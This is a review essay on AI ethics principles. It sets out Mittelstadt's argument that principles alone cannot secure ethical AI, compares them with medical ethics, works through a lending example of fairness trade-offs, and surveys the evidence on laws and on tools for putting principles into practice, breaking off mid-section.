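# AI ethics principles and practice: Mittelstadt's critique and the evidence since

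## AI ethics principles and what applying them involves

An AI ethics principle is a short, general statement of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as fairness, transparency or people's control over their own decisions. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups published dozens of lists of such principles between 2016 and 2019. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, pointed out that these lists resemble the principles of medical ethics, but argued that they would probably achieve less because AI development lacks four things that medicine has. Other researchers have since reviewed the tools meant to put principles into practice and studied whether the principles change how developers behave.

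The early lists were short. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. New Atlas reported in *Move over Asimov* that each principle needed the agreement of 90 percent of the scientists to be included. Google published seven principles on 7 June 2018, including “avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias” and “be accountable to people”. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them “concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development”, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *The 4 types of AI Google says it won’t develop*.

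Public bodies also published principles, including three prominent sets in the spring of 2019. In April an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system reaches its results and know who answers for them). On 22 May the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, announced that its 36 members and six other states had adopted five principles and five recommendations to policymakers. On 25 May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Chinese science ministry backs, released fifteen principles. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) compared these lists in *From What to How* and found them remarkably similar, but called the consensus "fragile". The lists are worded differently, so nobody can be sure that the signatories mean the same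 thing, and no law stops a country or a company from swapping its list for a more convenient one.

### How far the documents agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles, 88% of them from after 2016, and sorted their vocabulary into eleven themes. No theme appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six ranged from beneficence, or doing good (41), to dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had its own.

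These counts may overstate how much the documents agree. The reviewers grouped terms such as “equality”, “redress”, “accessibility” and “reversibility” under “justice and fairness”, so the 68 documents counted there may have little else in common. Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement when they examined what the documents meant. Issuers who wanted transparency differed over whether to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or investments in AI. Some wanted to secure fairness through technical standards and others through a right of appeal. Hardly any issuers defined responsibility, and the parties they held responsible ranged from individual developers to “industry”. Some of the advice also conflicts. Larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

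The number of AI ethics documents has kept growing. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, considered 730 documents and kept 436 that were in English, freely accessible and advisory rather than binding. They took only documents that an earlier review or repository had listed, so the true number is higher. Transparency and fairness are still among the most common principles, appearing in 82.5% and 75.5% of the 200 guidelines, from 46 countries, that *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* covers.

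Allègre, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Comment l’éthique de l’IA parle d’équité*, examined the grammar of the word “fairness” in a looser version of the same collection, containing 553 documents. The word was the subject of a verb 63 times and the object of a preposition 731 times. In the sentence diagrams their software produced, it was attached to “and” 476 times, most often next to transparency or accountability, and to “define” only 57 times. They suspect that “fairness” is a buzzword. They may be right, but they had not corrected the diagrams by hand, and a document can mention a term in a list and define it carefully several pages later.

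### How medicine uses its four principles

The medical model Mittelstadt had in mind is principlism, which bases ethical reasoning on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Applying the principles requires specification, which means making a principle precise enough that a doctor knows what to do in a given kind of case, and balancing, which means deciding which principle gives way when two conflict.

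A woman is bleeding heavily after an operation and refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Her doctors expect her to die without it. Beneficence favours the transfusion and respect for autonomy favours leaving her alone, and such general principles can't settle the conflict. Specification turns "respect autonomy" into a more concrete rule, such as not giving a treatment that an adult has refused, provided that she is able to make the decision, understands what refusing means, and is not under pressure from someone else. The doctors can check these conditions. If they hold, autonomy outweighs beneficence, and the doctors can help her only with treatments she accepts, such as drugs or fluids that contain no blood.

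Clinicians don't have to work this out from scratch, though. In many countries, an adult who is able to decide can legally refuse treatment, even when refusing will kill her. Courts have applied that rule to blood transfusions. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld damages against a doctor who had transfused an unconscious woman carrying a card that refused blood. Hospitals turn rulings like this into policies on who assesses the patient, what goes in the notes and whom to call at night. Difficult cases, such as when the patient seems confused, her brother does all the talking or she is fifteen, go to an ethics committee or a judge, and the answer guides the next case. Mittelstadt describes clinical work in much the same way. He says doctors rarely invoke the high-level principles explicitly. They work within institutional policies, reason from precedents and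 specified rules, and use the principles as the language in which they argue.

So when people say that principles work in medicine, they are mostly describing the machinery underneath the principles.

### From a principle to an effect

A principle for AI has a similar distance to travel. Mittelstadt writes of specifying high-level principles into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements. Two further steps matter for anyone who wants to know whether the exercise did any good: people have to build the requirement into their working routine, and the routine has to make a difference to somebody. For an invented lender that uses software to approve loans, the whole route might run like this:

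1. Principle: the lender promises to be fair to two groups of applicants.
2. Norm: people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.
3. Technical requirement: on test data, approval rates among people who repaid differ between the groups by no more than two percentage points.
4. Working routine: an analyst runs the test before every release, and a named manager holds the release back if it fails.
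5. Effect: people who can afford a loan, and whom the old system would have turned down, now get one.

Each step needs a decision that the previous step does not settle, such as whether to choose two percentage points or five, or who can overrule the manager. Mittelstadt concludes that even if everyone endorses the principle, the norm and the requirement each need their own justification.

Researchers have worked on the third step. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviews the measures that computing researchers have proposed for checking AI systems against the eleven themes from Jobin's review. It links each measure to system attributes, hazards and harms, which is useful because a measurement of a model does not directly show harm to a person. But the lender must choose a norm before it can choose among measures, and the difficulty begins with that first choice.

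### What the lender's promise leaves open

Suppose each group has 100 loan applicants. In Group A, 60 would repay the loan, and in Group B, 30 would. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the lender can tell exactly which applicants would repay.

The lender could approve everyone who would repay and no one else. It would then lose nothing, but it would approve 60% of applicants from Group A and 30% from Group B.

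It could instead split the same 90 loans equally, 45 to each group. It would then have to refuse 15 people in Group A who would have repaid and approve 15 people in Group B who will default. Among people who would repay, the approval rate is 75% in Group A (45 of 60) and 100% in Group B, so this rule breaks the norm in the list above.

“Equal approvals” also allows more than one policy. If the lender approves *a* people in each group, with *a* anywhere from 30 to 60, it refuses 60 − *a* people who would have repaid and approves *a* − 30 who will default. These mistakes always total 30, so the lender can decide only who bears them.

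| Rule | Approved in A and B | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 and 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal approvals at 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 (all in A) | 0 |
| Equal approvals at 45 | 45 and 45 | 15 (all in A) | 15 (all in B) |
| Equal approvals at 60 | 60 and 60 | 0 | 30 (all in B) |

People can disagree about which rule is fair. Someone who prefers the accurate rule can point out that equal approvals deny loans to 15 people in Group A who did nothing wrong and leave 15 people in Group B with a debt they can't pay. Someone who prefers equal approvals can ask why so few people in Group B would repay. If employers and banks shut the group out for decades, a rule based on likely repayment prolongs that exclusion, and access to credit is one way out of it.

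The promise to be fair is not enough to decide between them, and more data wouldn't help, since this lender already has perfect foresight. The disagreement is about what fairness is. Mittelstadt counts fairness among the “essentially contested concepts”, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts whose meaning reasonable people dispute because their moral and political views differ. Both camps can sign the same document when its principle is vague, and they discover the dispute when somebody has to write the requirement.

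### Three failures that people call “the gap”

Complaints about a gap between principles and practice are common in this literature, and they conflate at least three failures that need different remedies.

One problem is that nobody has agreed on what the principles require in practice. If a lender's directors promise fairness without choosing a rule for it, one team of engineers may equalise approval rates while another aims for accuracy, and both can report that their system is fair. Jobin and colleagues found a similar gap in the 84 documents they reviewed, where it was unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. Better software cannot settle these questions without a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

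Principles can also fail because they lack a usable method. Suppose the directors do choose, and want people who would repay to have equal chances. Without perfect foresight, the analysts can't apply that choice directly, because a lender sees who repays among the people it approved but never learns what the people it refused would have done. They need a way to estimate this, and the promise doesn't contain one. Morley and colleagues describe developers who are frustrated at how little abstract principles help with their daily work, and cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. Such figures show a demand for help, but not whether the help works once people have it.

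Principles can also fail to change conduct. The lender has a rule and a test, the new model fails the test, and the manager releases it anyway because the quarter is closing. A better test would not have changed that decision. In a review for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *In the realm of paper tigers*, Haas and Gießler (2020) examined more than 160 guidelines and found that only a fraction had the enforcement mechanisms they needed.

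### What would show that a principle changed anything

Showing that a principle changed conduct requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without it. A before-and-after figure alone doesn't provide that comparison. Suppose the lender publishes its promise in January, and over the following year its approvals in Group B rise from 25 to 30 per hundred applicants. Over the same period, approvals at competitors that made no promise rise from 25 to 29 per hundred because wages are rising. If the competitors are a fair guide to what would have happened anyway, the promise explains about one extra approval per hundred applicants. A lender with forty branches could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing twenty to adopt the new rule first and comparing them with the other twenty.

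Real cases are harder to interpret, partly because the pressures that lead a company to adopt principles can also change its conduct directly. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It published its principles days later. The published principles therefore can't explain the decision, and the protests could well account for both. Firms that publish principles may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case a simple comparison of firms with and without principles would overstate the principles' effect.

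The stage at which a study measures the effects of principles also matters. Developers who have read a set of principles might answer a questionnaire differently and then build the same system. They might run a new test before every release and never act on the result. A study that compared questionnaire answers or testing practices would detect these changes, but it wouldn't show whether anything changed for the applicants.

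Six years after Mittelstadt's paper, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says there is “little” evidence that these documents have meaningfully changed the design of AI systems. For this claim it cites Mittelstadt, who compared two occupations and did not measure anyone's conduct. Little evidence of an effect also doesn't establish that there was none, which would take the same kind of comparison as showing an effect.

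## Mittelstadt's argument from the differences between AI and medicine

Mittelstadt argues in four steps:

1. AI ethics has adopted principles that closely resemble those of medical ethics.
2. The principles have shaped medicine because doctors share an aim and owe duties to their patients, inherit a long professional history, have proven methods for turning principles into rules, and answer to courts and professional bodies.
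3. AI developers have little or none of this.
4. So principles alone will probably not do for AI what they have done for medicine.

Mittelstadt's conclusion allows that principles may do some good now, and more if AI development acquires what it lacks. He said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) that “a simple copy and paste of ethical principles from the field of medicine” would not be enough. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) goes much further, calling AI principles meaningless because people dispute what they mean, isolated because the industry largely ignores ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Mittelstadt has less to prove than Munn, since he claims only that principles will achieve less in AI than they did in medicine, not that they achieve nothing.

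### What doctors have and developers lack

A doctor and a patient may disagree about a treatment, but both want the patient to get better. Mittelstadt thinks this common aim makes principles easier to apply. The law reinforces the aim with a fiduciary duty, which requires the doctor to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. At the invented lender, the analyst works for the company, the directors answer to its shareholders, and nobody has a duty to put the applicant first. If fairness costs money, somebody has to argue for it against the company's interests. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions become competitive instead of cooperative.

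Hospitals also have budgets, and drug companies want profits. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from putting those pressures ahead of patients, while the laws that covered AI in 2019 were patchy. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend more on regulation and less on shared aims. If rules can restrain a profit-seeking drug company, they might also restrain a profit-seeking lender, even if it shares no aim with its applicants.

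A little evidence also suggests that commercial work can go together with concern for patients. Ebbesen and Pedersen (2007), in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, interviewed twelve people in Denmark. Four molecular biologists at a private drug company and four cancer doctors wanted to help sick people, while four biologists at a public university mainly wanted to answer basic research questions. The company made ethical evaluation a priority because it expected consumers and investors to punish bad behaviour. Interviews with four company biologists can't settle much, though, and drugs are developed for patients, unlike loan models.

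Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. Véliz recounts in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* that the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, stated that a patient's obedience should be “prompt and implicit”. The current code gives patients who can decide for themselves the right to refuse any treatment. Scandals drove some of the profession's most important reforms. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report, which set out principles for American research, followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left people with syphilis untreated for four decades. The nearest equivalents for developers are the codes of the ACM and the IEEE, two large associations for computing and engineering. Mittelstadt finds these codes short and theoretical, with few specific rules of behaviour.

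Mittelstadt doubts that developers can easily catch up. They come from many disciplines and work in large teams, on systems that no single person fully understands. When something goes wrong, it is hard to trace the fault to one decision. Developers may also never learn the effects of their choices. A surgeon usually sees the patient again, but an analyst who set a threshold may never meet anyone it excluded. He cites research that links distance from potential victims to unethical professional conduct.

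Agreement on a principle doesn't justify the rules derived from it, as the lender's choice of threshold showed, and AI developers have no proven method for choosing between rules. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and accreditation schemes that work through such questions and revise the answers. Researchers have devised methods for technology, such as value-sensitive design, which brings the people affected and their values into the design process. Mittelstadt objects that these methods have been tried mainly in universities, and that it is hard to show with them how far a finished product reflects the values that went in. A company also has to pay for the consultations and the ethicist, and it can drop both when a deadline approaches.

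Doctors who behave badly can lose their licences, and patients can sue them. The ACM can expel a member, but in most countries an expelled software engineer can keep working. Mittelstadt thinks principles without sanctions may give the public false assurance, and the research he cites on codes of ethics found that these codes had effects only where organisations embedded and enforced them.

### His five recommendations

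To fill some of these gaps, Mittelstadt wants AI ethics initiatives to explain how they expect to bring about change, and to back this up with binding accountability, documentation of models and datasets, and independent audits. He also wants companies to let researchers study real commercial systems, so that individual cases can become precedents, as they do in medicine.

His most demanding proposal is to license the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He calls it a “regulatory oddity” that societies license professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace professional judgement. He argues that AI ethics should cover organisations and their business models, because a code for individuals focuses attention on unethical employees even when the product itself should not exist. He also wants people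 to stop looking for a technical fix and treat ethics as a continuing process in which disagreement is normal.

Licences for individuals and ethics for organisations could work together. An engineer who refuses to approve a system has more power if the company can't hand the job to somebody without a licence. This would work only if the law required a licensed engineer's approval, and Mittelstadt doesn't work out the details.

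### Did the four principles change medicine?

The comparison assumes that doctors act differently because of the principles, and that the four conditions explain why. Mittelstadt relies mainly on the bioethics literature for these assumptions, and there is less direct evidence for them than the argument requires.

Doctors' attitudes did change. In 1961, 90% of the American doctors who answered a questionnaire preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1977, Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to staff at a university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell them (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). This shift towards respect for autonomy came before Beauchamp and Childress published their textbook in 1979. Earlier codes may have contributed, and the textbook may have helped the new attitude to last.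 In both surveys, the doctors gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy, although the later group put more emphasis on their training. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, a history of the relationship between doctors and patients, describes the causes of paternalism's decline as “notoriously difficult to pin-point”.

A change in attitude also doesn't guarantee a change in patient care. In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995), Connors, Dawson and colleagues first observed 4,301 patients at five American teaching hospitals and found that only 47% of physicians knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. They then ran a trial with another 4,804 patients. Doctors in one group received estimates of each patient's prognosis, and a specially trained nurse talked with patients, families and staff about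 what the patients wanted. In that group, 40% of patients discussed their preferences about resuscitation, against 37% in the control group, and the programme did not reduce pain or time in intensive care.

The trial tested information and communication, so it doesn't show that the principles failed. But more than half of the doctors didn't know something basic about what their patients wanted, even though they were licensed and worked in a profession with a shared aim, a long history and malpractice law. The four conditions are evidently not enough to make doctors act on a principle.

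Doctors may also absorb a principle without reading the document that contains it. For *Do-not-attempt-resuscitation orders*, researchers questioned 522 Swedish doctors and nurses. While 81% believed that staff should always ask patients before deciding against resuscitation, only 29% of the doctors had read the national ethical guidelines. Staff had discussed the decision with only 38% of patients, but many patients were too ill to take part. Of those whom staff considered able to take part, 79% did so.

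Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether people who care more about a principle judge cases differently. She asked 94 first-year psychology students to compare six principles two at a time (the usual four, plus confidentiality and truth-telling) and calculated how much weight each student gave each principle. Avoiding harm had the highest average weight, 0.25, while the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. The students also judged four medical scenarios, including one about a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses. Their weights did not predict their judgements, as the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.12 and none was statistically significant.

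Page concludes that people say they value the principles but don't use them directly in making decisions. Her study is too weak to support that conclusion. The participants were not doctors, and many gave inconsistent answers when they compared the principles. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so she could easily have missed a weak link. More importantly, Beauchamp and Childress think the weight of each principle depends on the case, not on a fixed ranking, so people who reasoned exactly as they recommend might show no correlation.

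Studies of doctors give a more favourable picture, but they rely on what doctors say. Ebbesen and Pedersen found all four principles reflected in their interviews. In *Presentation of ethical criteria during medical decision-making for critically ill patients*, Jöbges, Kumpf and colleagues (2022) gave intensive-care doctors in Berlin a hypothetical case in which the patient's condition steadily worsened. The 24 who gave usable answers treated the patient's will as the leading consideration. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated autonomy at 4.83, the hospital's internal guidelines at 3.54 and economic guidelines at 2.65. Yet only five raised the patient's ability to consent or the involvement of a legal representative. In the case of the woman who refused a transfusion, what the doctors may do depends on that kind of check.

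If principles achieved little even in medicine, they would probably achieve even less in AI, so Mittelstadt's warning against relying on principles alone still holds. His recommendations have weaker support, because they assume that principles would work better if AI development had licences, precedents and sanctions, and medicine offers only weak evidence for that. Licences and sanctions might still be worth having for their direct effects.

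### Replies and other lessons from medicine

*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) responds to Munn, but much of its argument also applies to Mittelstadt's claim that AI lacks methods for translating principles into practice. Lundgren describes one set of guidelines that breaks seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements. He considers a requirement usable if a person can tell whether a developer has met it, even if it doesn't explain how to meet it. He also defends some vagueness. Reasonable measures of fairness can be mathematically incompatible when two groups differ and predictions are imperfect, so a general principle can call for fairness while more detailed guidelines require developers to choose a measure and disclose it.

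This would help at the lender, because the directors would have to announce which fairness rule they had chosen, and applicants and journalists could object. But disclosure doesn't make the choice a good one, and Lundgren concedes that it helps less where customers have few alternatives. Some of his examples are also too vague to settle the hard decisions. One requires developers to ensure that explainability and performance are "appropriately balanced", and two teams could disagree about whether they had done that. A long list of requirements also isn't a proven method until somebody shows that developers follow it and that it helps.

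Lundgren agrees that guidelines have no force on their own, but thinks the remedy lies outside them. He points to the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare that they meet European standards, often without an outside inspection. But this example tends to support Mittelstadt, because a company that misuses the mark can face penalties under product law, while one that ignores its own AI principles often faces nothing comparable.

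Other defenders of principles think the argument overlooks how principles shape a profession's culture. The law can require doctors to obtain consent, but a doctor who believes in autonomy will make sure the patient understands the options, while one who thinks doctors know best may just collect the signature. If AI developers talked about fairness as often as efficiency, they might notice different problems and follow regulations more willingly. This is plausible, and the reversal over cancer diagnoses suggests that a profession's attitudes can change within a generation. But doctors acquire their culture through shared training and professional identity, which Mittelstadt thinks developers lack. This argument also defends principles combined with regulation, so it is compatible with his conclusion about principles alone.

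Véliz published her comparison with medicine shortly before Mittelstadt's article appeared, and she is more hopeful than he is. She calls the analogy between digital and medical ethics “quite close”. She points out that virtually no hospitals had ethics committees before the 1970s, and that now it is hard to find a hospital without one. She takes this as evidence that technology companies can build similar institutions. She proposes licences for computer scientists and engineers, and a committee in every technology company that could block grossly unethical projects. Committee members would need secure jobs whatever they recommended.

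That independence is the difficult part to achieve. In April 2019 Google dissolved an AI ethics board about a week after forming it. Véliz acknowledges that private interests dominate the digital world more than they do medicine, and a company has little reason to fear a committee it can abolish. Her proposal is close to Mittelstadt's, since both want outside bodies to hold developers to account. They disagree mostly about how encouraging the medical precedent is.

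Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, compares AI with public health. A doctor treats one patient at a time, but public health officials, much like the lender, make decisions for whole populations, in which one group's gain may be another's loss. Nyrup shares the worry that general principles hide disagreement and give little help with trade-offs, and turns to values that govern how people make decisions. The lender might, for example, publish its reasons, consult both groups of applicants and let people appeal. If public health is the better comparison, it matters less that AI has no equivalent of the individual patient, but someone would still need to make the lender follow the procedure.

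### Law and voluntary promises in 2026

The European Union's AI Act now provides some of the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing, but important parts have yet to take effect. Bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and duties for companies that supply general-purpose models since that August. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside other products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

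Providers must already mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

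If the invented lender operated in the EU, it would therefore have another year before the high-risk rules applied to its loan software. Even then, the Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. It doesn't require individual developers to hold a licence or give them a doctor's duty to put someone else's interests first.

Companies can withdraw promises that the law doesn't require them to keep. Mittelstadt warned that nobody could take a long-term commitment to self-regulation for granted, and two prominent companies have since revised their commitments. Google's 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, but it dropped the list in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and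 governments should work together on AI that supports national security. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Two cases are enough to show that the commitment can't be assumed, though not how often companies abandon their promises. Both companies made the change openly and gave reasons, and Anthropic's may be correct. But a doctor can't announce that she owes her patients less because another hospital has lower standards. She would risk her licence, and so would the doctors at that hospital. If competition makes it pointless or harmful for one company to keep its promise alone, the remedy is a rule that also binds its competitors,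 which no company can create through its own principles.

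## Reviews and trials of tools for applying principles

Mittelstadt complains that AI development has no proven methods for applying principles, though there are many unproven ones. By 2019, researchers, companies and campaign groups had published software, checklists, documentation templates and audit procedures for this purpose. Morley and colleagues set out to map these tools in the same paper that compared the lists of principles.

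### A grid of principles and stages

An earlier interview study at five companies had found developers who knew that ethics might matter but whose employers gave them no tools for it. Morley and colleagues suspected that such tools existed but hadn't spread beyond the research literature. They searched three academic databases and Google in February 2019 and followed weekly alerts until mid-July. They checked more than 1,000 results for relevance, whether a developer could act on them, and whether they applied across industries. They reviewed 425 sources, many of which were not tools. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, count 106 tools and methods in Morley and colleagues' finished typology.

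The typology is a grid. Its five rows are the four principles of medical ethics plus explicability, and its seven columns are stages of development, which the researchers took from the British data protection regulator's framework for auditing AI. To place tools in the grid, they first translated each principle into requirements, mostly borrowed from the European Commission's expert group. The requirements for justice, for example, include avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible, allowing audits and offering redress. The researchers concede that some of this looks ad hoc. They put the protection of fundamental rights under beneficence, though it could reasonably go under justice.

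The paper fills in the row for non-maleficence as an illustration:

| Stage | Tool | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the use | Privacy by Design | Seven general principles, such as making privacy the default |
| Design | Privacy impact assessment | A step-by-step procedure for achieving privacy by design |
| Obtaining data | DataMin | Code that passes on only the data a program needs |
| Building | Tutorial on adversarial robustness | Mathematics and code for training models to withstand inputs designed to fool them |
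| Testing | Verification of an agent's decisions | A method for confirming that an autonomous system never deliberately picks an option it has classed as unsafe |
| Deployment | Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit | Questions for advocates to ask when a public service considers an automated system |
| Monitoring | Privacy audit | A structured check against common privacy principles, such as limits on what data to collect |

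These tools help in very different ways. A programmer can run DataMin, while Privacy by Design is another list of principles that someone would have to specify before using. The deployment toolkit is for lawyers and campaigners dealing with public bodies, so an analyst at the invented lender would have little use for it. Four of the seven tools concern privacy. A lender that used all seven would protect its applicants' data well but learn almost nothing about the harm of refusing someone a loan or giving them one they can't repay.

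### Where the tools are, and where they are missing

The tools were spread unevenly across the grid. Explicability at the testing stage had the widest choice, mostly statistical methods that estimate which inputs drove a model's output. Morley and colleagues suggest this is because explaining a model looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, and because people expect a system they can explain to be easier to hold to the other principles.

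They doubt that these explanations help the person receiving them much. Some methods produce counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. A mortgage company that turned a woman down because of her gender could tell her, perhaps truthfully, that a higher income or more collateral would have got her the loan, and she would never learn the real reason.

But some of the imbalance arises because the researchers left out the large literature on fairness in machine learning, most of which deals with statistical definitions. They explain in a footnote that a decade of work would not fit into one row of a table. With that literature included, the row for justice might have looked just as crowded.

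Few tools helped developers assess how a system affects individuals once it is in use, and even fewer assessed its effects on society. Almost no tools were available for the deployment stage. The researchers attributed this to how hard it is to turn complicated human behaviour into a simple, general tool. The lender would therefore have many ways to examine a model before release but few ways to find out what happened to applicants.

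Most of the tools were also hard to use. They came with little advice on how to apply them, and even the free code libraries often had thin documentation and required a lot of skill. A shorter workshop version, *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research* by Morley, Floridi and colleagues, rated the maturity of the tools as mostly low. The reviewers based their judgment on reading about the tools and did not watch developers try them.

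### Too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable

Morley and colleagues also thought that almost all the tools were too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable, a problem they took from the philosopher Marcus Arvan. Software that enforced equal loan approval rates everywhere would be too strict, because it would impose one meaning of fairness even where people had good reason to reject it. A checklist that asked a lender whether its model was fair would be too flexible, because the lender could pick whichever definition the model already met. A tool that learned what counts as fair from past decisions might be unpredictable, because nobody could predict its result for a new case.

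The claim about "almost all" tools is hard to check because the paper doesn't say which tools have which fault. Its standard may also be impossible to meet. People disagree about what fairness requires, so software that adopts one view will look too strict to people who hold another, and software that adopts none will look too flexible.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They expected to have missed many tools, including those for a single industry and those that companies keep for themselves or sell to clients. Real projects don't pass neatly through seven stages, and a developer who is past planning and sees public consultation listed under that stage might wrongly decide it is too late to consult anyone. The researchers also could not say whether any of the tools made AI systems easier to govern.

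### Ethics as a Service

Two years later, in *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) turned from the tools themselves to who should choose and run them. They argued that tools were setting standards for AI systems although hardly anyone had tested the tools, so a company could choose whichever one made its product look best. They added that many tools could detect a problem, such as a biased dataset, but gave little help in fixing it, and that developers tended to treat a tool as a one-off test even though the system and its uses kept changing.

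The researchers took the name of their remedy from cloud computing. A customer can rent finished software, which the provider controls almost entirely, bare servers and storage, which the customer controls, or something in between, a platform on which customers build their own applications. The researchers compare finished software to an outside body dictating a company's principles, procedures and audits, which they consider too strict. They compare bare servers to a company writing its own principles and auditing itself, which they consider too flexible. They prefer the equivalent of the platform, where the company and the outside body share the work.

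An independent, multidisciplinary board would negotiate an ethical code with the people the company's systems might affect. It would also set a procedure for the company to follow when deciding whether to build a system, while building it and after releasing it, and it would audit the company's conduct as a whole. The company's staff would decide what each principle means for a particular product, choose and use the tools, and publish each decision, the reasons for it and who made it. At the lender, the analysts would still choose the fairness rule, but they would have to defend it in public to a board they didn't appoint.

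The board is supposed to offer staff a range of "proven-effective" tools, but the same article finds little evidence that any tool has an effect. The article also leaves open whether board members should be paid, whether the board should audit a process it designed, and who decides to stop a harmful system. The last question matters most for the lender, because if no one has that authority, its manager could go on releasing models that fail the test.

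In 2021 Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups and employed several of the researchers, was running a partial pilot with a framework of questions, consultations and an ethics board. The article gives no results from it. In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) questioned the assumption behind this work that practitioners know about ethical problems and are trying to deal with them. They surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 28% found ethical design specifications appealing and 13% had used any. The difference is about eight people, in a sample the researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists.

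### What evaluations of tools measure

A tool can be easy to use and still change nothing, so Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, separate usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change). In late 2022 they listed 243 tools. They removed those that were unavailable, too abstract to use directly (such as Privacy by Design), too narrowly technical, or not really tools, which left 145. From these they picked a varied set of 27 and read 37 publications about them.

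Most of the evaluations measured usability. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly, and only two of those set out to study it. Both examined workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

In a typical evaluation, one person sat alone with the tool and worked through a made-up task on a public dataset, such as German credit records or figures from the 1994 American census. Such tests can reveal serious faults. In one, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did using only the tool. But the tests leave out most of what would happen at a real lender, where an analyst needs time to run the test and a manager who will act on the result. Berman and colleagues also point out that usability can work against a tool's purpose, because designers want tools to fit smoothly into existing routines, and often those routines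 need to change.

Because the researchers chose the 27 tools for variety, their counts can't be used to estimate proportions among all tools, and companies may have run better evaluations without publishing them. Still, the sample included ten software toolkits and tools from industry, universities and civil society, so the neglect of effectiveness is unlikely to be limited to one part of the field.

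A more recent test has the same weakness. Hladikova and colleagues started from the 2019 typology, removed tools that were no longer available, added newer ones, and made a free online guide with a section on self-driving cars. In January 2024 they emailed a survey to 40 companies in that industry and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents found the guide relatable, but they asked for more detail, precise instructions and examples, and often described the language as too high-level, much the same complaint developers had made about the principles. With nine volunteers, even the favourable result is weak evidence, and finding a guide relatable does not show that it leads to safer cars.

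### Does documentation help engineers notice problems?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it should not be used for. She gave 23 machine learning engineers an ethically troublesome facial recognition task with an unfamiliar set of training images. Some also received a datasheet. All of them thought aloud as they worked, so Boyd could record when someone noticed an ethical problem without revealing the study's purpose by asking about ethics.

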